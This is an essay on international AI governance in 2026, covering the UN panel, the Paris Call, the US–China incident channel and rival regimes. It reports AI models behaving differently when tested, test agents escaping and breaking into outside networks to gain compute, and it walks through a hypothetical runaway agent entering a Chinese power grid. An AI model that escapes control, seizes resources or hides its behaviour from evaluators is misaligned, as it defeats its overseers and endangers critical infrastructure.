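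The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the selection had not been transparent and that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She said the United States would not give up authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Her objection to the selection is partly justified, since the Assembly voted on a list that officials had already drawn up. But the panel has no authority over American policy, and its 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese who serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The United States has more reason to worry that governments seeking to regulate American companies could cite the panel's findings.

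The UN's scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers health, education, work, human rights and children as well as security. According to the report, developers of frontier models design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The report also warns that some models can recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently as a result, and that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

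These problems create what the panel calls an evidence dilemma for governments. Governments that act early may make rules for the wrong risks, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, but here the companies also hold much of the evidence. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but little evidence about which of them work.

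The panel also says it does not know how much AI raises the risk that terrorists will create a pandemic, or whether productivity gains in particular tasks will lead to faster growth. Military AI is excluded, which leaves out part of the rivalry that makes a treaty difficult. The report represents a broad consensus among the 40 members, though none had to endorse every sentence. A full report is due in 2027.

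### The Geneva meeting and the November vote

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The meeting covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Governments, companies and other groups had sent more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations (2026).

Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's mandate, which is to discuss cooperation, share good practice and help close digital divides. It does not include negotiating commitments. The Geneva meeting gave every government access to the same evidence, but there is no sign that any accepted a new duty there. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

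In late November 2026 Russia put a draft resolution on AI governance to a General Assembly committee. The United States and the European Union objected, but the committee approved it, with 79 countries in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The draft supported the work of the panel and the Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Vesti reported that it also called for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposed a monopoly by a few states or companies.

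The two votes should not be read as a collapse in support for the panel:

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Appointing the panel's members | A Russian draft on AI governance |
| In favour | 117 | 79 |
| Against | 2 | 57 |
| Abstaining | 2 | 47 |

European governments had voted for the panel in February, and many may have rejected the November text because Russia wrote it or because they objected to other parts of it. But the November vote shows how easily the panel's work can become part of a wider dispute. If governments come to associate the panel with one side, its findings will have less influence on the other.

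### Two scientific reports with the same chair

Before the United Nations commissioned a shared review of the science, governments at Bletchley Park had requested the one that became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report and the UN panel have the same basic purpose, which is to give governments an account of the evidence that they can all use.

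| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa |
| Outside advice or appointment | About 30 governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of all non-military AI |
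| American position | Supported the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | Voted against appointing the members |

The two projects have overlapping purposes and involve some of the same people. Besides Bengio, panel members such as Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany had advised the earlier report. The UN panel also cites the 2026 safety report on the evidence dilemma and for its conclusion that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

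Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the two groups had examined the evidence separately, since a mistake in the first report can pass to the second. The same applies to the panel's figures for American and Chinese computing power, which come from the incomplete data of Pilz and colleagues discussed earlier.

The AI summits and the United Nations also compete to some extent for authority. DSIT, the British technology ministry, said the interim safety report marked the first time the international community had come together to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI. The United Nations (2026) called the panel's report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. The panel argues that other expert reviews are valuable but limited by geography, subject or a lack of continuity. It describes the AI summits and the institutes' network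 as partial and ad hoc, and suggests that the UN could host a continuous discussion open to every country.

The competition has done little harm so far because the two reports are useful in different ways. The safety report can examine a technical risk in detail without also covering farming and education. The UN panel gives developing countries a part in choosing the experts, and its members serve until February 2029 regardless of the next summit host's views on safety. Fixed terms matter because, as the Paris summit showed, a host that wants to discuss investment can push Bengio's report aside.

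However, the arrangement depends heavily on Bengio, who has long warned about catastrophic risks. A government that disagrees with those warnings could dismiss both reports as the work of one school of thought. The UN panel's makeup partly counters that objection, since forty people from different fields and countries, including a Chinese cloud computing expert and an American linguist, accepted its main findings. The two projects could make their agreement more convincing by having separate teams examine the most disputed questions before comparing their answers.

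### The proposals of late 2026

In November 2026 three leaders proposed new international commitments on AI safety. Macron was the first, with a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the six signatory governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as a supporter, although most reports mention it only as a participant.

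The Paris Call is more detailed than the last two summit texts. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories will develop a common framework for testing models, building on the institutes' network. They will focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to let qualified outside experts evaluate their models and to have a way to shut the models down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

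None of this is binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the text but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. The most useful promise may be the public collection of test results, because outsiders could see which companies had contributed and compare their models. However, a company could publish its favourable results and withhold the others by describing them as sensitive.

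Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles to sell their products, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This would turn it from a promise into a condition of market access, much as New York and London have used access to their markets to put pressure on foreign banks. No government has yet adopted the idea.

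Macron spoke by video to an AI safety summit that the United Nations co-hosted in Barbados. At the summit, on 23 November, Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). At the end of the summit, he asked them only to begin discussions, which is a much smaller request and probably a more realistic one after the divided vote in New York. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments to act on it.

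The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the third proposal on 30 November. Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
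- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

British Prime Minister Burnham said the world could not wait for the Manchester summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which warned that AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

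The G20's advantage over the other two forums is that it includes the United States, China and the European Union and is small enough for serious bargaining. The idea also has some support outside Europe. At the G20 summit in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global AI compact with human oversight (The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*). But the United States did not attend that summit and declined to join its declaration (Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*). The other members went ahead anyway and could do the same in Manchester, but the result would not cover most of the leading developers.

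Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By early November, Reuters reported that he had softened his position and accepted guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Burnham would therefore have to offer rules that the United States believed China would also follow, and that belief depends on testing and verification methods that governments have barely begun to develop together.

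### What shared findings can change

Voluntary promises have already influenced law. The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks, and most of the leading developers did so. The European Code of Practice and California's SB 53 then asked for similar frameworks, which California made compulsory for the largest companies. Legislators might have come up with this requirement without Seoul, but they found it easier to require what companies had already agreed to and knew how to do. Test methods from the institutes' network could enter law in the same way.

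Shared findings can also keep disagreements about measurement from turning into conflicting rules, for instance between the institutes' network and WAICO, which says it supports the UN's leading role. Governments could reduce this risk by inviting Chinese experts to joint tests of models with published weights, which would not give them access to secret ones. CAISI's mission of securing American dominance in standards makes this harder, as does China's likely suspicion of a network that the United States helped to found.

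Evidence does little to settle a conflict of interests. The United States and China agreed in 2023 that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, then spent the next three years trying to gain an advantage over each other. Climate policy is a discouraging precedent. Since 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has given governments a shared account of the science. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which makes the findings hard to disown, but global emissions still rose for decades.

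Governments have even less of a stake in the AI panel's findings because they do not approve its text. This let the panel publish within four months of its first meeting, which is a great advantage when the technology changes quickly. But it also lets a government ignore the report without contradicting anything it has accepted. The findings are more likely to affect developers if governments with large markets include them in the conditions for selling a model. A few governments could do this without waiting for a treaty, and they would have a stronger case if they all used the same tests.

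## The United States–China channel on AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI. This is the only bilateral arrangement on AI safety between the two leading AI states. Neither government has publicly explained what counts as an incident or how the channel will work.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

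The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the second round of talks never took place after President Trump returned to office in 2025. Both governments published the Lima commitment, but neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

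The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. On the flight home, Trump said he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths and does not mention AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention it either in a long briefing that his ministry published. Four days later, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between governments (Gong (2026), in *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*), but he did not mention a protocol.

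The September agreement is firmer because both governments announced it in similar words. After Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House said that the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI, super intelligence (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry announced the same two measures but called the technology AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, while the ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*).

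Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced new chip curbs. In China's account, both leaders promised more cooperation on AI, and Xi called for closer coordination to keep the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that the United States had not yet published its own account. The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

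Bessent's description leaves the scope of that agreement unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying it first to "any military decisions" and then, in the same interview, to "major" operations. A rule for every decision would affect software that selects targets or steers drones, while a rule for major operations would change much less, since political leaders and senior commanders normally order those.

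| Meeting | What both governments confirmed | What one side added |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The two countries would hold talks on AI | Bessent: a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel and a regular dialogue | White House: an agreement to say "super intelligence" |
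| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific new commitment | Bessent: human involvement in military decisions |

The next opportunity to settle the details is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The two leaders will have to divide their time between AI and tariffs, because their countries' trade truce expires on 10 January. The summit as a whole is unlikely to produce AI rules, since the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

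### What the two sides have to settle

An incident channel lets one government warn the other, or ask what is happening, before either acts on a guess. A case from the spring of 2026 shows why this could matter. According to a CNN report retold in Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst realised the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the case to the new channel.

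This might not count as an AI incident, because no system escaped or attacked anything. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent's examples of critical threats were AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The United States proposed limiting alerts to threats to national security. Wang reports that the two sides had not settled who would judge whether a threat met that standard, and that China did not want the United States to decide alone.

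A broad definition of an incident would flood the channel with reports. Wang cites a British count of 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day. But if each government reports only what it considers serious, it can withhold anything embarrassing. The two governments could agree on a short list of events that always require a warning, such as an agent entering the other country's power grid or military networks. Each could also have the right to ask about other events.

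The two governments must also decide who answers on each side. Bessent has led for the United States, but the Treasury does not run cyber defence or command troops. China had not publicly named an office by the time of the September agreement. Whoever answers must be available at all hours, able to reach companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces quickly, and willing to talk. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, even though the two countries had agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries.

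Governments cannot warn each other about accidents that companies hide from them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said Chinese laboratories were afraid to reveal anything that might damage their reputations, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). In October, researchers reported that a group of AI agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had sought information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said it had found no deliberate targeting. The United States has a similar problem, because state reporting rules may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody.

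### How one incident might unfold

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents and some of them escape, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Looking for more computing power, they break into the network of a Chinese electricity company. The Chinese engineers who notice the break-in cannot tell whether the intruder is a runaway agent or an American military unit preparing to cut off the power, because both would enter the same systems.

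China's duty officer sends the time of the break-in, the network addresses involved and a sample of the code through the channel. The American officer traces the addresses to a cloud provider, which identifies the customer. Two hours later the company confirms that the agents are its own and shuts them down. The Americans tell China the time of the shutdown beforehand, and Chinese engineers see the activity stop at that minute.

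This proves that the Americans can stop the agents but not that the break-in was an accident, since an attacker could stop them too. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case. The most convincing evidence would be information that an attacker would want to keep secret. For example, the United States could list every Chinese system the agents had entered, including those where China had not yet discovered the intrusion. A spy agency would lose valuable access by doing this, although it might disclose some systems to hide others.

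The company's records would also help if they showed that the agents had been told to solve a harmless test problem and had broken into American and Canadian computers on the same night. China might suspect forgery, so companies could regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of their logs with a body that both countries trust. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The company could then prove that it had not altered the records without publishing all of them or handing over the model's weights. China would have to reveal something too, since describing the break-in would show the Americans how China had detected it.

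An early warning would be more persuasive than an explanation given after China had complained. Suppose China initially thinks an accident and an attack equally likely, and expects the United States to warn it of 80 per cent of accidents and to falsely report 20 per cent of attacks as accidents. A warning then lowers China's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 20 per cent, while silence raises it to 80 per cent. The channel could therefore make things worse if a company hides an accident from the American government, because China would take the government's silence as evidence of an attack.

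A government could also abuse the channel by attacking with AI agents and then apologising for the attack as if it were an accident. If the two governments investigated each incident together, this would be harder to repeat.

### Lessons from the Cold War

A channel for AI incidents would have much the same purpose as the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union, which let each side explain an alarming event before the other misread it. The two countries agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one important message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline used teleprinters instead of telephones so that each side could write in its own language and take time to translate. In June 1967, after Israel attacked the American ship Liberty during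 the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the hotline to explain that American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by changing how the US and Soviet navies behaved. Their ships and aircraft had often harassed each other, sometimes causing collisions. The agreement required crews to keep clear of one another, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles. Naval officers met every year to review complaints.

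Both arrangements lasted because they were inexpensive, imposed the same duties on each side and required neither to give up weapons. The naval agreement also left most complaints to professionals who understood the danger and could discuss it in private. But neither arrangement limited the rivalry itself. By common estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. The naval agreement did not restrict the number of ships or where they could sail, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

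The September agreement provides for something like the hotline for AI, but it includes no rules comparable to the naval ones. Such rules might require companies to test agents only on isolated computers, or forbid both governments to let agents operate unsupervised inside each other's power grids. They would be harder to enforce than the naval rules because a captain could see and photograph a ship that came too close, while an AI agent can work through rented computers in several countries with nothing to identify the country behind it.

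### Joint leadership or crisis management

The channel can be read as a first step towards joint leadership. The United States and China have most of the leading developers, and theory suggests that two states can share the burden of preventing a harm that threatens both. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they came to trust the same tests, they could ask their own companies to pass them and then invite other countries to adopt them.

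The Cold War offers some support for this view. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, and later sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fear of nuclear weapons led to all three agreements despite the arms race, though the hotline did not cause the two treaties.

On the other reading, the channel is only a crisis tool. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded after the May summit that future talks would limit risks without resolving the main conflicts (*Predictability Without Breakthrough*, 2026). American officials have made similar statements. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump said in September that the United States was too far ahead to want to share its advances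 (VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*). Bessent said in May that the United States would put its own values into AI practices and "roll those out to the world". That would amount to American leadership with China's consent, and China has given no sign that it would agree.

The evidence so far fits the second reading better. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to restrain their developers or to offer anything to other countries. Even dual hegemony, in which each power supplies a different public good, would require more. A crisis tool is still valuable if it stops a runaway agent from starting a conflict. Joint testing would be the clearest sign that the two governments were moving beyond a crisis tool, because each would have to let the other influence how it judged its own companies' models.

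### The view from other countries

Every country benefits if the United States and China avoid a war over a misunderstanding, including countries outside the channel. The warnings, however, are a club good, because they go only to the channel's members. Australia is not a member, although OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government data portal. If the United States told China about a flaw that agents were exploiting worldwide, hospitals in Brazil or India might learn of it much later.

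Other governments may also worry that the two powers will define dangerous AI to suit themselves. They could, for example, agree to treat the publication of powerful model weights as a threat, which would deprive poorer countries of models they rely on. China has tried to answer this concern through its spokesman, who called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global governance but said the United Nations should have the central role. The United States has refused to let the dialogue lead to global governance. This may reassure governments that fear rule by two powers, but it gives them no way to take part.

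After the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, Britain, West Germany, France and other countries signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union. Other governments could copy the AI channel in the same way if the United States and China published its definitions and procedures, even if they kept the messages secret. The two countries could also promise to pass on warnings to any country whose systems were affected. A country that hosts large data centres would have something to offer in return, because the agents in the next incident may be running on its computers.

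## How far the cases amount to rival regimes

Whether the current cases amount to rival regimes depends on who may join, whether the rules conflict and what could reconcile them. The answers differ between frontier safety and compute. WAICO appears under both because it plans to work on technical standards and access to technology.

| Subject | Institution | Who may join? | Do its rules conflict with others'? | What could reconcile them? |
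|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | EU model rules | EU countries, though foreign companies must comply to sell there | Mostly extra work, with a possible clash over Chinese data law | Agreements to share confidential information |
| Safety | Council of Europe convention | States that negotiated it, and others by unanimous consent | No | The EU plans to apply it through the AI Act |
| Safety | AI summits | States the host invites | No binding rules | A shared scientific report |
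| Safety | Testing institutes' network | Selected governments, without China | No rules, only test methods | Joint tests |
| Safety | UN panel and Dialogue | Every UN member | No rules | Both exist to provide common ground |
| Safety | US–China incident channel | Two states | No rules for developers | A regular dialogue |
| Safety | WAICO | Any sovereign state | No standards yet | Its support for the UN's leading role |
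| Compute | American chip controls | The United States decides alone | Yes, with China's policies | Temporary trade truces |
| Compute | Pax Silica | No written rule | Nothing binding, but a draft letter would bar members from WAICO | Nothing |
| Compute | WAICO | Any sovereign state | No rules on chips yet | Nothing |

The safety institutions overlap a good deal and rarely conflict, but this offers limited reassurance because most of them have no rules that could conflict. China stays out of some of them but takes part in the summits, the UN bodies and the incident channel.

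Compute governance is closer to a split, because the United States and China restrict each other's supplies. But this is more a conflict between two countries' export policies than between two regimes. China does not offer other countries an alternative set of rules on chips, and neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has binding ones.

WAICO could become a rival on compute if its members took a position against export controls. At its first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for non-discriminatory access to computing power and models for all countries and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. If WAICO endorsed this position, then whenever Malaysia and Indonesia enforced the American licence rule, they would break a principle they had accepted. For now, the position is that of one member,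 which is under heavy American sanctions.

### What the mapping studies found

Two research teams have compared AI institutions systematically. The larger project describes a regime complex along four dimensions. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* lists these as scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, which mean roughly how many institutions there are, how much they differ, how closely they overlap, and whether any has authority over the rest. The project's data cover 2015 to 2024.

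Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg published the main results in 2025 after coding more than a hundred institutions. They found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). With many bodies doing similar work, governments have plenty of room for forum shopping, and nobody has the authority to stop it. But the study ends before Pax Silica, WAICO and the UN's new bodies. The number of institutions in a region is also a poor guide to its power, since Europe has many institutions but few frontier developers.

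Guey and colleagues coded only fifteen institutions and documents, but asked what they stand for as well as how they are organised. They scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles, then calculated its orientation:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Scores can range from −2 to +3. The team also rated how widely membership is open, from 0 to 1, and gave a point each for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Its scores for some of the fifteen were:

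| Institution or document | Entry | Orientation | Openness of membership | Organisation (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Testing institutes' network | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Universal | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
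| UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation | Universal | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| China's 2023 governance initiative | Universal | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| WAICO, as proposed | Universal | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Guey and colleagues concluded that a second pole is forming in AI governance. Western-led bodies admit countries that share certain values and focus on rights and safety, while WAICO would admit any sovereign state and focus on development. Only China's own 2023 initiative, a declaration rather than an organisation, shared WAICO's combination of openness to all states and focus on development.

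The index supports a weaker conclusion. China's 2023 initiative and UNESCO's recommendation, which is also open to every country, are only half a point apart, the smallest change a coder can make. A different judgement on a single principle could therefore put UNESCO level with the Chinese initiative. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score some cases differently and that they have not run a formal reliability test, in which several people code the same documents separately and compare results. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so a check by a team elsewhere would be especially useful.

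The formula is also lopsided, because an institution with full marks for all five principles would score +1 rather than zero. WAICO could have reached its +2.0 with full marks for safety, if it also had full marks for sovereignty, development and openness and none for rights. A wide gap between two scores therefore shows that the institutions emphasise different principles, not that their rules conflict. Guey and colleagues also chose the cases to represent four blocs, so it is unsurprising that the results show blocs.

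None of the fifteen cases governs compute, where the conflict is sharpest. On safety and development, Guey and colleagues themselves think the evidence fits WAICO better as a place for developing countries to agree on positions and take them to larger forums than as a rival set of rules.

### WAICO's actual members

Guey and colleagues wrote in June 2026, a month before WAICO's founding, and stated three expectations that its membership and rules could contradict.

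As expected, WAICO attracted mainly developing countries that were largely absent from Western-led bodies. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that the first 29 signatories included no member of the G7 or the EU. Those two groups have 31 member countries between them, so a random selection of 29 of the UN's 193 members would include four or five of them on average.

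They also expected WAICO not to require its members to share political values. Xinhua's summary of the founding agreement mentions no such requirement, and the signatories range from Brazil and South Africa to Cuba and Laos. But WAICO admits only sovereign states, which is itself a political condition. China does not accept that Taiwan is a sovereign state, so WAICO will almost certainly exclude Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

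The remaining expectation was that few WAICO members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which was founded in 2020, mostly by advanced economies, to promote AI consistent with human rights and democratic values. Three of the first 29 WAICO signatories belong to the partnership: Brazil, Senegal and Serbia. Malaysia has been invited to join. Yicai names eight later signatories, including Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, and none of the eight is a member of the partnership.

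The overlap is small, but not much smaller than chance would produce. The partnership lists 28 countries, and 29 countries chosen at random would include about four of them. The partnership merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, and counting every OECD country as well raises the expected number to between six and seven. The absence of G7 and EU countries is therefore better evidence of a divide than the small overlap.

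WAICO's members also have links to other Western-led bodies. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya signed the Bletchley declaration, and Kenya helped found the network of testing institutes. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024, and Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica. These countries can pass information between groups, but most have too little influence over frontier developers to settle a dispute.

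Many countries had no part in the earlier institutions. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles, the Global Partnership and the first two summits. It found that 118 countries took part in none of them and only the G7 members took part in all seven.

About 20 of WAICO's first 29 signatories, or around 70 per cent, were among those 118 countries. The 118 make up 61 per cent of all UN members, so WAICO recruited from the excluded countries only slightly more than chance would predict. Roughly 90 of them had still not signed by August 2026, so most had not moved from one camp to another. These countries now have a seat in the UN's Global Dialogue, but the Dialogue cannot negotiate rules.

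### Rivalry without clear sides

None of Drezner's four outcomes fits AI as a whole. The New Delhi summit text comes closest to a sham standard. The incident channel shows that the United States and China can agree, but it is too limited to count as a harmonised standard.

The clearest rivalry over safety rules is between the United States and the EU, not the United States and China. The EU's testing duties conflict with the American-led AI Opportunity Statement, and other countries could adopt either position. But the EU has joined Pax Silica, so the disagreement has not produced two separate groups of countries.

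The United States and China want different things on compute, as the great powers do in Drezner's rival standards, but only the United States has other countries following its rules. Rival standards could emerge quickly if China began to export chips in large numbers, because those countries would then have another supplier.

Some countries try to avoid taking sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India do this by delaying commitments, aligning with each side only on some issues and acting as intermediaries on standards. It argues that they can bring competing regimes closer together. But all three belong to Pax Silica and none has signed the WAICO agreement. Indonesia, Malaysia and Kazakhstan are better evidence against a clean split because they have joined a Chinese-led organisation while cooperating with the United States on chips or supply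 chains.

### Military and strategic AI

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, argues that the idea of a regime complex fits only part of AI governance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Max divides it into "low AGI", which companies sell to the public, and "high AGI", which states develop for intelligence work and war. Regulators, engineers and researchers deal directly with one another on commercial systems, so overlapping institutions can develop common practices. Security officials have little contact with a rival's secret programme and have to guess its purpose, so they assume the worst.

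On this view, strategic AI has opposed security structures rather than a regime complex. Max's examples include military AI programmes in NATO and China, and American chip controls set against Chinese self-sufficiency. Each side wants an advantage at the other's expense, so the two are not offering different solutions to a shared problem. They also lack the shared norms, openness and means of verification that a regime depends on.

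The AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and the UN's new bodies all leave out military AI, which supports Max's argument. But Cold War rivals agreed on rules for naval encounters and nuclear exports, so opposed security structures don't rule out a regime.

Max also expects cooperation on commercial AI to survive alongside strategic rivalry, as trade and energy links between the EU and Russia survived the crisis over Ukraine that began in 2014. That comparison now supports a more pessimistic conclusion, because the EU banned most Russian oil and sharply reduced its purchases of Russian gas after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Max accepts that governments may deliberately extend a conflict into commerce. They can do this more easily in AI because commercial and strategic systems use the same chips, and often the same models.

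The argument is therefore more convincing for compute than for safety. A Chinese data centre full of advanced chips is a loss for the United States if its aim is to stay ahead, but an AI agent that escapes its developer's control is a problem for both countries, whether a company or an army built it.

### Whether fragmentation does harm

Some kinds of fragmentation do little damage. If one country has weak rules on AI in hiring, most of the people harmed live there. But a dangerous frontier model can harm people everywhere, so one lax jurisdiction may undermine strict rules elsewhere.

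Suppose five countries each have one developer that could release such a model. Without strict rules, each developer has a 10 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, and strict rules cut this to 1 per cent. If the risks are independent of one another, the overall chance is:

| Situation | Chance of at least one dangerous release in a year |
|---|---|
| No country has strict rules | 41% |
| Four countries have strict rules | 14% |
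| One developer then moves from a strict country to the lax one | 21% |
| All five countries have strict rules | 5% |

Partial cooperation is worth having in this example, since it cuts the risk by about two-thirds. But even if the four strict countries eliminated their own risk, a risk of 10 per cent would remain from the lax country, and developers that moved there would increase it. The example leaves out the possibility that good tests and security methods spread to the lax country without an agreement, or that developers there take more risks to catch up.

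### One central body or many

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA, and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described several institutions with different functions as more likely than a single agency, which is what happened.

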